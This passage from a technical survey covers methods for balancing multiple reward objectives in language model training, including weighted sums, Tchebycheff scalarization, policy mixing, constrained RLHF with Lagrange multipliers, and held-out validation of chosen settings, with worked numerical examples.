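| 0.5 | 18.2% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 91.3% | 35.9% |
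| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 30.3% |

The step from 0.5 to 0.75 covers two thirds of the front, while the step from 0 to 0.25 covers almost none of it.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) analyzes this unevenness and shows that if each objective includes the drift penalty, every weighting has exactly one best policy and the weights reach the whole front. The proof assumes that the policy can take any form and that training finds the optimum. The method trains models at a few weights, measures the distances between neighboring results, and uses those distances to choose new weights that should space the results evenly. In the example, the three intermediate weights would be about 0.53, 0.61 and 0.70.

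### Tchebycheff scalarization

A developer who must choose one finished model, without mixing, may still want a model in a dent. Tchebycheff scalarization can select it. The developer sets an ideal result z for each objective and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

score = −max over objectives of w × (z − r)

With an ideal of 90% on both objectives and weights of 0.5, Cautious and Full each have a largest weighted shortfall of 30 points, while Balanced has 17.5 and wins. Any undominated model can win under this rule if the ideal is slightly above every model's score on each objective. To make a particular model win, the developer sets each weight to 1 divided by that model's shortfall on that objective. All its weighted shortfalls then equal 1, so another model could beat it only with a smaller shortfall on every objective, and would therefore dominate it.

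The rule ignores every objective except the one that is furthest behind, which makes it awkward for training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smooth version:

score = −h × log Σ e^(w × (z − r) / h)

A small h gives nearly the original rule, and a large h ranks results almost as a weighted sum does. With scores written as fractions, Balanced wins at h = 0.1 (−0.244 against −0.305 for the other two) but loses at h = 1 (−0.868 against −0.854). The amount of smoothing, like the choice of ideal point, can therefore change which result wins.

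The smooth rule makes most sense when policies are deterministic. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for simulated city planning, where the policy divides a fixed stock of resources and the front can have dents.

### Changing the trade-off after training

Several methods let users change the weights without another training run. Rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one specialist model per objective from the same starting point and then averages the models' parameters θ:

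θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₖθₖ

The λs add up to 1, and changing them gives a new model with very little computation. Unlike choosing between the specialists at random, averaging their parameters doesn't guarantee rewards that lie between theirs. If the specialists' parameters are far apart, the averaged model may do poorly on every objective.

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) reduces this drift by averaging the specialists every few steps and continuing from the average. Averaging after every step is equivalent to training on a weighted sum, and averaging only at the end gives rewarded soups. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained to summarize Reddit posts, the average score was 0.453 for the weighted sum, 0.473 for rewarded soups and 0.485 for the iterative method. However, both averaging methods used the best of seven sets of λs, chosen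 with the reward models that also supplied three of the four parts of the final score. Selection bias may therefore account for some of their lead over the weighted sum. On a task of generating DNA sequences, the weighted sum and rewarded soups tied at 0.567, and the iterative method reached 0.593.

Another approach is to train a single model that reads the desired weights in its prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, call their version MO-ODPO. Each training step works as follows:

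1. Draw random weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and write them in front of the prompt.
2. Let the model write two answers.
3. Score both with a separate reward model for each objective, and add the scores using the drawn weights.
4. Make the answer with the higher total more likely relative to the other.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and on summaries, using Google's PaLM 2 models at 11 weightings. The method's front dominated those of rewarded soups and two other methods. Soups made from specialists trained with the same kind of update (step 4) scored higher on each single objective, but the team judged the soups' trade-offs to be worse.

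The reward models that scored these fronts were also used in training, which favors any method that exploits their errors. Gupta and colleagues therefore had a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare the answers. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than the other methods', which supports the result.

How often training draws extreme weights also matters. On the helpfulness task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summarization task, drawing mostly intermediate weights produced nearly the same behavior whatever the prompt requested. The best way to draw the weights differed between tasks, so a developer would have to tune this too.

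PRISM keeps the objectives apart for longer. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train one policy per reward plus a negative policy that learns what bad answers look like on any of the rewards. All of them share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix. At each token, every policy gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and PRISM combines them:

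combined logit = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₖzₖ − γz₋

Here z₋ comes from the negative policy, and the sum of the αs minus γ equals 1. For whole answers, the underlying mathematics gives the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards minus a shared penalty, so PRISM changes how the model learns its trade-offs more than it changes the objective. Combining the policies token by token only approximates that optimum. It also multiplies the computation, since three rewards require four sets of logits per token.

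On science questions, the team rewarded correct answers and correct format. The overall score averages accuracy, format and the share of answers that had both right:

| Starting model | Weighted sum | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.2 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The overall score of 71.3 appears to be an error. On GPQA, the harder of the two benchmarks, PRISM's three results with this model were 88.0%, 29.2% and 25.7%, which average 47.6, but the paper's table gives 58.5. With the correct average, the overall score would be 65.9 and the lead would shrink from 8.0 points to 2.6. PRISM's large lead with the DeepSeek model comes mostly from format. On GPQA, 81.3% of its answers had the right format and 33.0% were accurate, compared with 27.7% and 30.8% for the best alternative.

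The weights steered the model as expected. In a test on tool calling with rewards for correctness, format and length, raising any one policy's weight to 0.55 gave the best result on that policy's measure.

### Small portfolios of models

A provider can also keep a handful of ordinary models chosen to cover all reasonable weightings. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, define such a portfolio by a guarantee. For every weighting w, at least one model in the portfolio must satisfy

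its score under w ≥ (1 − ε) × best possible score under w − δ

where ε and δ are tolerances that the developer chooses. Their algorithm, PALM, starts from a grid of weightings and avoids training a model for most of them. It can do this because the best possible score is a convex function of the weights, so its value between two weightings is never above the straight line that connects them. Suppose the best possible score is 60 at a precision weight of 0.4 and 64 at 0.6. At 0.5 it can be at most 62. If an existing model already scores 61 there, training another one could gain at most 1 point, so PALM skips it. At the end, it removes models that the others make unnecessary.

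| Task | Objectives | Weightings in the grid | Weightings optimized | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with brevity and helpfulness | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For the safety and assistant tasks, Kim and colleagues combined existing models during text generation, so these weightings needed no new training. Their portfolios generally covered the possible weightings better than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. They fixed the portfolios before testing them on weightings not used to select them.

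Evenly spaced weights can waste a model. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produced nearly the same answer to "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" as weights of 0 and 1. PALM's weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced a clearly different answer.

The guarantee covers only the rewards. "Best possible" means the best that the available training method can reach, and the guarantee does not rule out padding or any other fault that the reward functions miss.

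### How plain weighted sums compare

Outside language models, plain sums have worked well. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that training on the sum of the task losses, with standard regularization and stabilization techniques, matched or beat more complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that many of the complex methods work partly as regularization, which limits overfitting to the training data. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments with similar results, but notes that finding good weights still takes multiple training runs.

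*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that several population-based, constrained and weight-conditioned methods that seem to avoid weighted sums still optimize one at each update.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. In Liang and colleagues' tests of helpfulness and safety, the weighted sum scored 3.26 on one dataset, compared with 3.25 for a product of the rewards, 3.20 for GDPO and 3.41 for PRISM. Lu and Jiang compared nine methods, including smooth Tchebycheff, and found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell with REINFORCE under every method that learned at all, not just weighted sums. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum showed this interference, so the more complex methods helped there.

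A weighted sum with well-chosen weights is therefore a strong baseline, and a new method should have to beat it when both get about as much tuning. Methods such as MO-ODPO and PRISM have a separate advantage because they offer many trade-offs after one training run.

### What a front leaves open

A Pareto front removes the settings that nobody should choose, but someone still has to pick one of the others. Choosing weights in advance is hard because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Comparing finished models is easier because the trade-offs are more concrete. For example, moving from Chen and colleagues' main model to the setting with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 adds 15.2 supported claims per answer but lowers precision by 1.1 points and win rate by 8.7 points. Deciding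 whether that is a good exchange requires the same value judgement that scoring weights express.

A front drawn from noisy scores also looks too good. Suppose 20 models all have a true precision and coverage of 60%, and each score has an independent error of 2 points. On average, 3.6 of the 20 will look undominated. The highest measured precision will be about 63.7% on average, as will the highest measured coverage. The chart will seem to show a trade-off between precision and coverage, although the models are identical.

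Adding objectives makes this worse, because a model needs luck on only one of them to look undominated. Among five equally good models measured on three objectives, 3.3 on average would look undominated by chance. None of Chen and colleagues' five settings dominates another, but this is therefore weak evidence that all five are worth keeping. Some of the differences between them, such as win rates of 36.9% and 54.4%, are still too large to be luck.

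Lu and colleagues draw their fronts from checkpoints saved during training, so a single run gives many chances for a lucky score. Researchers often compare fronts by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a fixed reference point. Adding a checkpoint can increase this area but never reduce it, so a team that evaluates more checkpoints tends to report a larger hypervolume even if the extra checkpoints are no better.

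## Constraints in place of weights

Instead of weighting every objective, a developer can set a minimum level for some of them and make another as good as possible. Each minimum is called a floor. The problem is then to find the policy that

maximizes J₀ subject to J₁ ≥ τ₁, …, Jₖ ≥ τₖ

J₀ is the average reward for the main objective, J₁ to Jₖ are the averages for the others, and τ₁ to τₖ are their floors. A ceiling on something unwanted, such as harm, works the same way.

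Floors can also decide between finished models. Suppose a team wants as many supported claims as possible from the five settings that Chen and colleagues trained, with a floor on the win rate:

| Floor on win rate | Settings that meet it | Chosen setting | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 44.2 | 45.7% |
| 50% | 2 | λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 32.8 | 51.8% |
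| 52% | 1 | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 0 | none | | |

Whether a setting meets its floor is uncertain. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the setting that scored 51.8% could have a true win rate below 50% or above 52%. A model with a true win rate of exactly 50% would score 51.8% or more about 13% of the time.

### How training finds the weight

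Constrained training applies the floors while the model is still learning. With one floor, the standard method starts from a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = J₀ + m × (J₁ − τ)

The constrained problem can be written as a game in which one player picks the policy to maximize L and a second player then picks the multiplier m, which must be zero or positive, to minimize L. If the policy misses the floor, J₁ − τ is negative, and the second player can push L down without limit by raising m. If the policy meets the floor, the second player can do no better than m = 0, which leaves L equal to J₀. The first player's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest J₀ among those that meet the floor, which is also the solution to the constrained problem.

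For any fixed m, the term m × τ is the same for every policy, so maximizing L means maximizing J₀ + m × J₁, a weighted sum with weights 1 and m. The multiplier m is thus a reward weight, and training has to find its value.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, use a simple rule for this. (They are a different team from the one at Meta.) Their main objective is to fulfill the user's request, and the floor applies to compliance with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Each training step works as follows:

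1. The policy writes a group of answers, and a judge model scores each one separately for usefulness and compliance.
2. The algorithm normalizes both sets of scores within the group, adds the usefulness score to m times the compliance score, and updates the policy.
3. It compares the average compliance score with the floor τ.
4. It sets the new m to max(0, m − η × (average compliance − τ)), where η is a step size.

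Suppose the floor is 0.80, m is 0.50 and η is 0.5. If average compliance is 0.70, m rises to 0.55, so compliance counts for more in the next update. If the average is 0.90, m falls to 0.45. If compliance stays above the floor, m eventually reaches zero and only usefulness counts.

At the solution, either the policy meets the floor exactly or the multiplier m is zero. A positive multiplier therefore means that the floor is limiting the main objective. *CAPO* (2026) uses the same principle to rewrite an AI agent's instructions, with one multiplier per constraint. In its tests, methods with fixed weights or fixed penalties failed to stay within the limits across different domains.

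The two Bellevue answers show what the multiplier means. Answer A has 95% precision and 30% coverage, and answer B has 70% of both. If the goal is to maximize average precision with average coverage of at least 50%, the best policy gives each answer half the time and reaches 82.5% precision. The multiplier must make the two answers equally good:

0.95 + 0.30m = 0.70 + 0.70m

This gives m = 0.625. Dividing the weights 1 and 0.625 by their sum gives precision a weight of about 0.615, the same value at which A and B tied in the ordinary weighted sum. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best possible precision falls as the coverage floor rises, 0.625 points for each point of coverage.

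At m = 0.625, however, A, B and every mix of them have the same weighted score, so training with that fixed weight could end at any of them. Adjusting m during training could instead make the policy keep switching between A and B, because the best policy jumps from one to the other at this value. Training would then meet the floor only on average over time.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this weakness in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their method guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies, not for the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with a modified update. In the Bellevue example, a drift penalty would also help by smoothing the jump.

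Some papers write down a Lagrangian but never adjust the multiplier. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, so its multipliers are ordinary reward weights, and it states that it does not solve a constrained problem.

### The first constrained methods for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. A positive cost means the answer is harmful. Training maximized the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold.

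The team first wrote the constraint to cover every answer, but changed it to cover only the average cost because it is hard to guarantee the safety of every answer with reinforcement learning. The average is a much weaker requirement. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a threshold of zero despite the one very harmful answer.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new human judgments, and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

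Dai and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by comparing it with fixed weights. They trained models with seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. The team didn't test any weights between 1 and 2, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

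Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to prevent over-optimization. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of a reference reply, and the other whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score averaged other measures of text quality and diversity. As either reward rose, this score first improved and then declined.

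Their best method kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding each reward at the level where the evaluation score had peaked. Because each reward has an exact target instead of a floor, its multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down. Over five training runs, this method and a version with floors both outperformed training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the team used ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the targets. The method with exact targets was also more stable than training with fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

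The targets had to be fairly precise, because setting them 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The team found the targets using the same evaluation score that it later used to compare the methods, so the constraints still had to be tuned on the evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the approach with a learned reward model and likewise found the target by plotting rewards against a gold model's scores.

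### Constraints with GRPO

GRPO's normalization can distort multipliers in the same way that it distorts reward weights. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if the algorithm combines the rewards first and normalizes the total, each multiplier's actual influence is

multiplier × standard deviation of its own score / standard deviation of the total

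Changing one multiplier changes the standard deviation of the total, which affects the influence of all the other terms.

They solve this by normalizing each score separately before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does for reward weights. *HIPO* does this too. The multiplier then has a more predictable effect, but Girgis and colleagues note that the method no longer optimizes exactly the original Lagrangian. The multiplier therefore no longer measures the exact trade-off between the objective and the constraint in their original units.

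They state each threshold as a rate of behavior. In one test, an agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid in which a fifth of the tiles were lava, without letting its battery run low. The limit for each kind of violation was 1%. Normalizing each score separately gave more stable training than combining the scores first. They also report better adherence to constraints on a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with equal or better task performance.

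*HIPO* tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts for training and 200 others for evaluation. In half of the pairs, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. The paper reports improvements in both compliance and usefulness. But the floor applies to average compliance, so a model could meet a floor of 0.7 by scoring 1.0 on the pairs without a conflict and 0.4 on the pairs with one, where compliance matters most.

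Constraints do not always protect an objective. Lu and Jiang compared nine methods, and the Lagrangian one, with adjustable multipliers, did not prevent the decline in Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy.

### Testing whether a model meets its floor

A training algorithm can only estimate whether a model meets its constraints, and a model that lands exactly on the limit has roughly an even chance of being on the wrong side of it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a separate safety test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

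1. Set aside part of the prompts for the safety test.
2. Train on the rest with a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. This leaves a margin and makes the model more likely to pass the test.
3. Run the trained model on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

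The upper bound is

average cost + t × standard deviation / √n

where n is the number of test answers and t depends on the required confidence. Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 3, the limit is 0 and the required confidence is 90%. With 100 answers, the bound is about +0.19, and the model fails. With 400 answers, it is about −0.01, and the same model passes.

If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that violates the limit at this confidence level. Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, and it never returned an unsafe model. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

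In another experiment, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B under five cost limits from 0 to −12, with one training run per limit. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF on 55% and less helpful on 30%, so the stricter constraint did not reduce helpfulness there.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It also still applies only to the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

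The same kind of test changes the choice among Chen and colleagues' settings. With 1,000 comparisons, the 90% lower confidence bound on the win rate is 49.8% for the setting that scored 51.8% and 52.4% for the one that scored 54.4%. If the team had to show that a model met the 50% floor, only the second would qualify.

### Are floors more honest than weights?

Floors have the advantage of setting requirements in units people can check. A weight of 0.1 on helpfulness means little outside the project that uses it, but an outside group can test whether a model meets a floor of 50% on the win rate, which requires the judge to prefer the new model at least as often as the old one. The requirement also stays the same when the model changes. Equal weights on grounding and coverage affected Qwen and DeepSeek very differently, whereas constrained training would search for a suitable weight for each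 model.

Chen and colleagues call their helpfulness comparison a "guardrail" against making the model less helpful than it was at the start, but they implemented it as a fixed weight of 0.1 rather than a floor. When they raised the weight on detail to 0.1, the win rate fell to 45.7%. A multiplier would have raised the helpfulness weight while the measured win rate stayed below 50%.

Floors still leave room for tuning on the benchmark. Moving the floor from 50% to 52% changes which of the Meta team's settings wins, so someone who has seen the scores could justify either one. Dai and colleagues changed their cost threshold from 0 in the first round to −3 in the later two. Moskovitz and colleagues built a version that automatically adjusts its targets during training based on the evaluation score. A floor is more trustworthy than a weight only if the developer sets it before seeing the results,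 preferably for a reason that does not depend on the benchmark, such as matching the model already in use.

Selection bias also affects floors. Suppose five settings all have a true win rate of 49%, and each score has an independent error of 1.6 points. The chance that at least one appears to meet a 50% floor is about 78%. The errors of real settings are correlated, which lowers this figure, but a search over many settings will still tend to find some that pass by luck.

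Another drawback is that a floor doesn't reward results above it. With a 50% floor on win rate, a model with 33 supported claims and a 50.1% win rate ranks above one with 32 claims and a 65% win rate, although most people would probably choose the second. This can be useful for safety. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the model was already safe enough, and training mostly improved helpfulness instead of making the model ever more cautious. For a quality that users always want more of, a developer can set a floor and also give the objective some weight above it.

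Floors can also be impossible to meet together. None of the Meta team's five settings reaches both 70% precision and a 50% win rate. Splitting requests between the two closest candidates would also fall short, since a mix with 70% precision would have a win rate of about 49.2%. If no policy can meet a floor, the simple update rule keeps raising the multiplier until the main objective hardly matters. Girgis et al. and Moskovitz et al. cap their multipliers, which keeps training more stable but leaves the floor unmet. HC-RLHF's "No Solution Found" result is more useful here because the developer then knows to relax a requirement or find a better model.

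Finally, a policy can satisfy a constraint by exploiting a flawed grader. A floor on precision alone would accept the one-sentence answer about Bellevue. Adding a floor on the number of supported claims would exclude that answer but still allow padding. The Meta team's setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0 would pass floors of 70% precision and 35 supported claims, although it had the lowest win rate. A floor on the win rate would reject this setting if GPT-4o were the judge. During training, however, the judge was a much weaker model, so a multiplier would have enforced helpfulness only as that model judged it.

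## Validating the chosen weights on held-out data

Whether a team uses weights or floors, the score of the setting it picks is probably too high. To find out how good the setting is, the team can test it on something that played no part in the choice. A score can be too high for several reasons, and which of them the test can reveal depends on what the team held out.

### What to hold out

Suppose the chosen version of the Bellevue assistant scores 73% on the benchmark that the team used to choose it, although its weights are really worth 67%. Holding out more things removes more of the error (the numbers are invented):

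| Test | Score | What the extra step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 73.0% | |
| New prompts from the same benchmark | 71.5% | 1.5 points of luck with the questions |
| New prompts and a new training run | 70.0% | 1.5 points of luck in training |
| New prompts, a new run and an unbiased grader | 67.0% | 3 points for needlessly long answers |

Testing the weights on a randomly held-out half of a benchmark corrects only for luck with the particular questions used to choose them, because any systematic mismatch between the benchmark and the intended behavior affects both halves equally. Holding out a whole benchmark can also reveal habits that help the model with one benchmark's topics or format. None of these tests can detect a problem with an objective that they all fail to measure.

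A new grader helps only if it doesn't share the old one's biases. Two language models may both favor long answers, for example, so people should also check some answers.

Random seeds belong on the list because a search can select a lucky one. Fregonara and colleagues tuned the seed along with other hyperparameters, and it accounted for 16–28% of the total importance, compared with 24–32% for the learning rate.

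The held-out material must also be absent from the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, cites work in which spurious rewards seemed as effective as true ones because earlier training data contained the evaluation.

### A held-out set scored once

The simplest protocol uses two sets of prompts:

1. Divide the prompts at random before training, keeping related prompts together. Two questions about Bellevue Hospital should go to the same side.
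2. Score every setting on the selection set and choose one.
3. Score the chosen model on the held-out set and report that score, whatever it is.

The held-out score is right on average because the team chose the weights without using the held-out prompts. This is no longer true if the team dislikes the score, changes the weights and tests again on the same prompts without a safeguard such as the reusable holdout or the Ladder.

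A score from a small held-out set can be less accurate than the original score. If 12 equally good settings score about 70% on 500 prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, picking the highest scorer inflates its score by about 1.5 points. Testing it on 200 held-out prompts would remove that bias, but the new score would have a standard error of 3.2 points.

### Development and unseen suites

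*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier project from the same institute, held out whole benchmarks. The team made decisions using a development suite that covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety, and evaluated finished models on a separate unseen suite. The unseen suite tested the same skills, except safety, with different benchmarks, and the team designed its prompts independently to resemble ordinary use.

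The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model's scores changed between the imitation stage and the final model, after preference training and reinforcement learning.

| Skill | Development benchmark | Change | Unseen benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.3 | GPQA | +3.8 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | −1.9 | AGIEval | +3.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH | +12.2 | DeepMind Mathematics | +3.1 |
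| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | BigCodeBench | −4.1 |
| Instructions | IFEval | +9.6 | IFEval-OOD | +6.7 |
| Average | | +3.9 | | +2.5 |

About two thirds of the average gain carried over to the held-out data. The gap was largest in mathematics, and larger still for the 70-billion-parameter model, where the MATH score rose by 9.3 points and the DeepMind Mathematics score by 0.1.

Selection probably explains little of this. The team chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval, but it had also trained the model on MATH's training problems and IFEval's types of instruction with reinforcement learning. The team attributes the gap in mathematics mainly to format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it disrupted their reasoning and the automatic grading. Testing on a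 random half of MATH would not have revealed this problem, because both halves have the same format.

The clearest example comes from leaving the team's synthetic "persona" data out of training, which lowered the IFEval score after the imitation stage from 72.8% to 53.6%. On IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 new types of instruction, the score went from 17.6% to 18.0%. The data therefore raised the development score by 19 points but had no measurable effect on the unseen benchmark. The gains from the mathematics data carried over much better, since leaving it out lowered the score by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics.

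Unseen suites have their own weaknesses. The coding benchmark has only 148 problems, so the 4.1-point drop amounts to six problems. Score differences between benchmarks are also hard to interpret. The final model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. The new instructions may be harder, though the team takes the gap as a sign of overfitting. Comparing changes in score on each benchmark, as the table does, partly avoids this problem.

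The lack of an unseen safety test matters because safety was the objective that got worse. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on the development safety tests fell from 93.1% after the imitation stage to 85.5% at the end. The unseen suite couldn't be used to check whether the drop was larger or smaller on other safety tests.

The comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct also depended on the suite. The 8-billion-parameter model led the Llama model of the same size by 64.8 to 62.2 on the development suite, but trailed it by 34.2 to 37.4 on the unseen suite. (The paper prints Llama's unseen average as 36.4, but the seven scores in its table average 37.4.) The reversal doesn't prove that the lead came from overfitting, because Meta may have used some of the "unseen" benchmarks itself.

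The practice continued with later open models, at least for base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks when developing Olmo 3's base model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) adopted the benchmarks of an earlier Olmo report, with six for development and four held out. One of those four is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that *Tulu 3* used for both development and training.

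### Repeating the split

A team with too few prompts for a separate held-out set can repeatedly split its prompts into random halves, choose the best weights on one half, score them on the other, and average the scores. If the team fixed its list of candidate weights in advance, this requires no retraining, since only the choice is repeated. The team may choose different weights on different splits, so the average describes the procedure of choosing from this list rather than one particular model.

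SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, is a refined version for prompt search. The quantity they ultimately care about is the average score on new questions if someone runs the search and deploys whatever it returns. SIREN estimates something narrower, the average score of a fixed shortlist under a stated rule for choosing from it:

1. Finish the search and freeze the shortlist.
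2. Take questions that the search did not use, and split them at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Turn each candidate's score s on the scoring half into a selection weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favor the best candidate.
4. Average the candidates' held-out scores using these weights.
5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

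To get a confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each question affects the estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the selection weights. It then reweights the questions at random 2,000 times and measures how much the estimate varies.

The smooth weights make this calculation reliable. In simulations that always picked the best candidate, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the top two candidates were moderately close. With smooth weights, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

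Another simulation used 500 questions and candidates that were all equally good. The highest-scoring of 50 candidates scored 4.0 points too high on average, while SIREN's estimate was off by 0.3 points. An ordinary 95% interval around the highest score contained the true score only 49.3% of the time.

With real models, reporting the best score did less harm. The researchers compared four methods in 176 cases of prompt search on mathematics and law questions, and judged each method against the value its own selection rule should have produced. The last column shows how often each method correctly identified whether the tuned prompts beat the default.

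| Method | Average error | Average size of error | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on all questions | +0.22 points | 0.22 points | 165 of 176 |
| One split | −0.66 points | 1.28 points | 126 of 176 |
| Repeated splits, best candidate each time | −0.44 points | 0.56 points | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | −0.05 points | 0.24 points | 165 of 176 |

A single split was the least accurate method by far, because it replaced a small bias with more noise. Repeating the split cut the typical error by more than half. SIREN removed most of the bias, but it was no more accurate overall than the plain best score.

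SIREN's rule also has a practical drawback for choosing reward weights. The main experiments set τ to 1, which would give candidates scoring 0.70 and 0.66 weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The resulting estimate would describe a nearly equal mixture of the two, but a team that releases only its best model needs an estimate for that model. Setting τ to 0.01 would give weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, but weights this uneven bring back the problem with the intervals.

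SIREN also treats the finished search as fixed. If earlier scores guided the choice of later settings, a full check would also have to repeat the search. Nested cross-validation does this by setting aside one part of the data at a time and running the whole search on the rest. Zhang and colleagues needed 20 complete searches to do this for one model on the law questions. For reward weights, trying 12 settings for each of five held-out parts would take 60 training runs.

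### Testing candidates with error control

Sometimes a team mainly needs to know which settings meet a floor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the general problem as controlling a risk, meaning a model's average loss on new data. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats this as a series of statistical tests:

1. List the candidates and set a limit on the risk.
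2. For each candidate, assume that its risk is above the limit, and calculate how surprising its measured result would then be. This is the p-value.
3. Correct for the number of candidates, so that the chance of approving even one bad candidate stays below a chosen level, such as 10%.
4. Choose freely among the candidates that pass.

The last step is safe because the guarantee covers all the approved settings at once. But it covers only the floor, so if the team picks the approved setting with the best measured precision, that precision still contains selection bias.

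Suppose the team has 12 settings, a floor of 50% on the win rate and 1,000 comparisons for each setting. The simplest correction divides the 10% error rate by 12, so a setting needs a measured win rate of 53.8% to pass. With only one setting, 52.0% would be enough.

Pareto Testing, which Bracha Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes each test less strict by splitting the data into two parts. The team uses the first part to find the undominated settings and order them, starting with those that seem to meet the floors by the widest margin. It then tests them in that order on the second part, each at the full 10% level, and stops at the first failure. A bad setting can be approved only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

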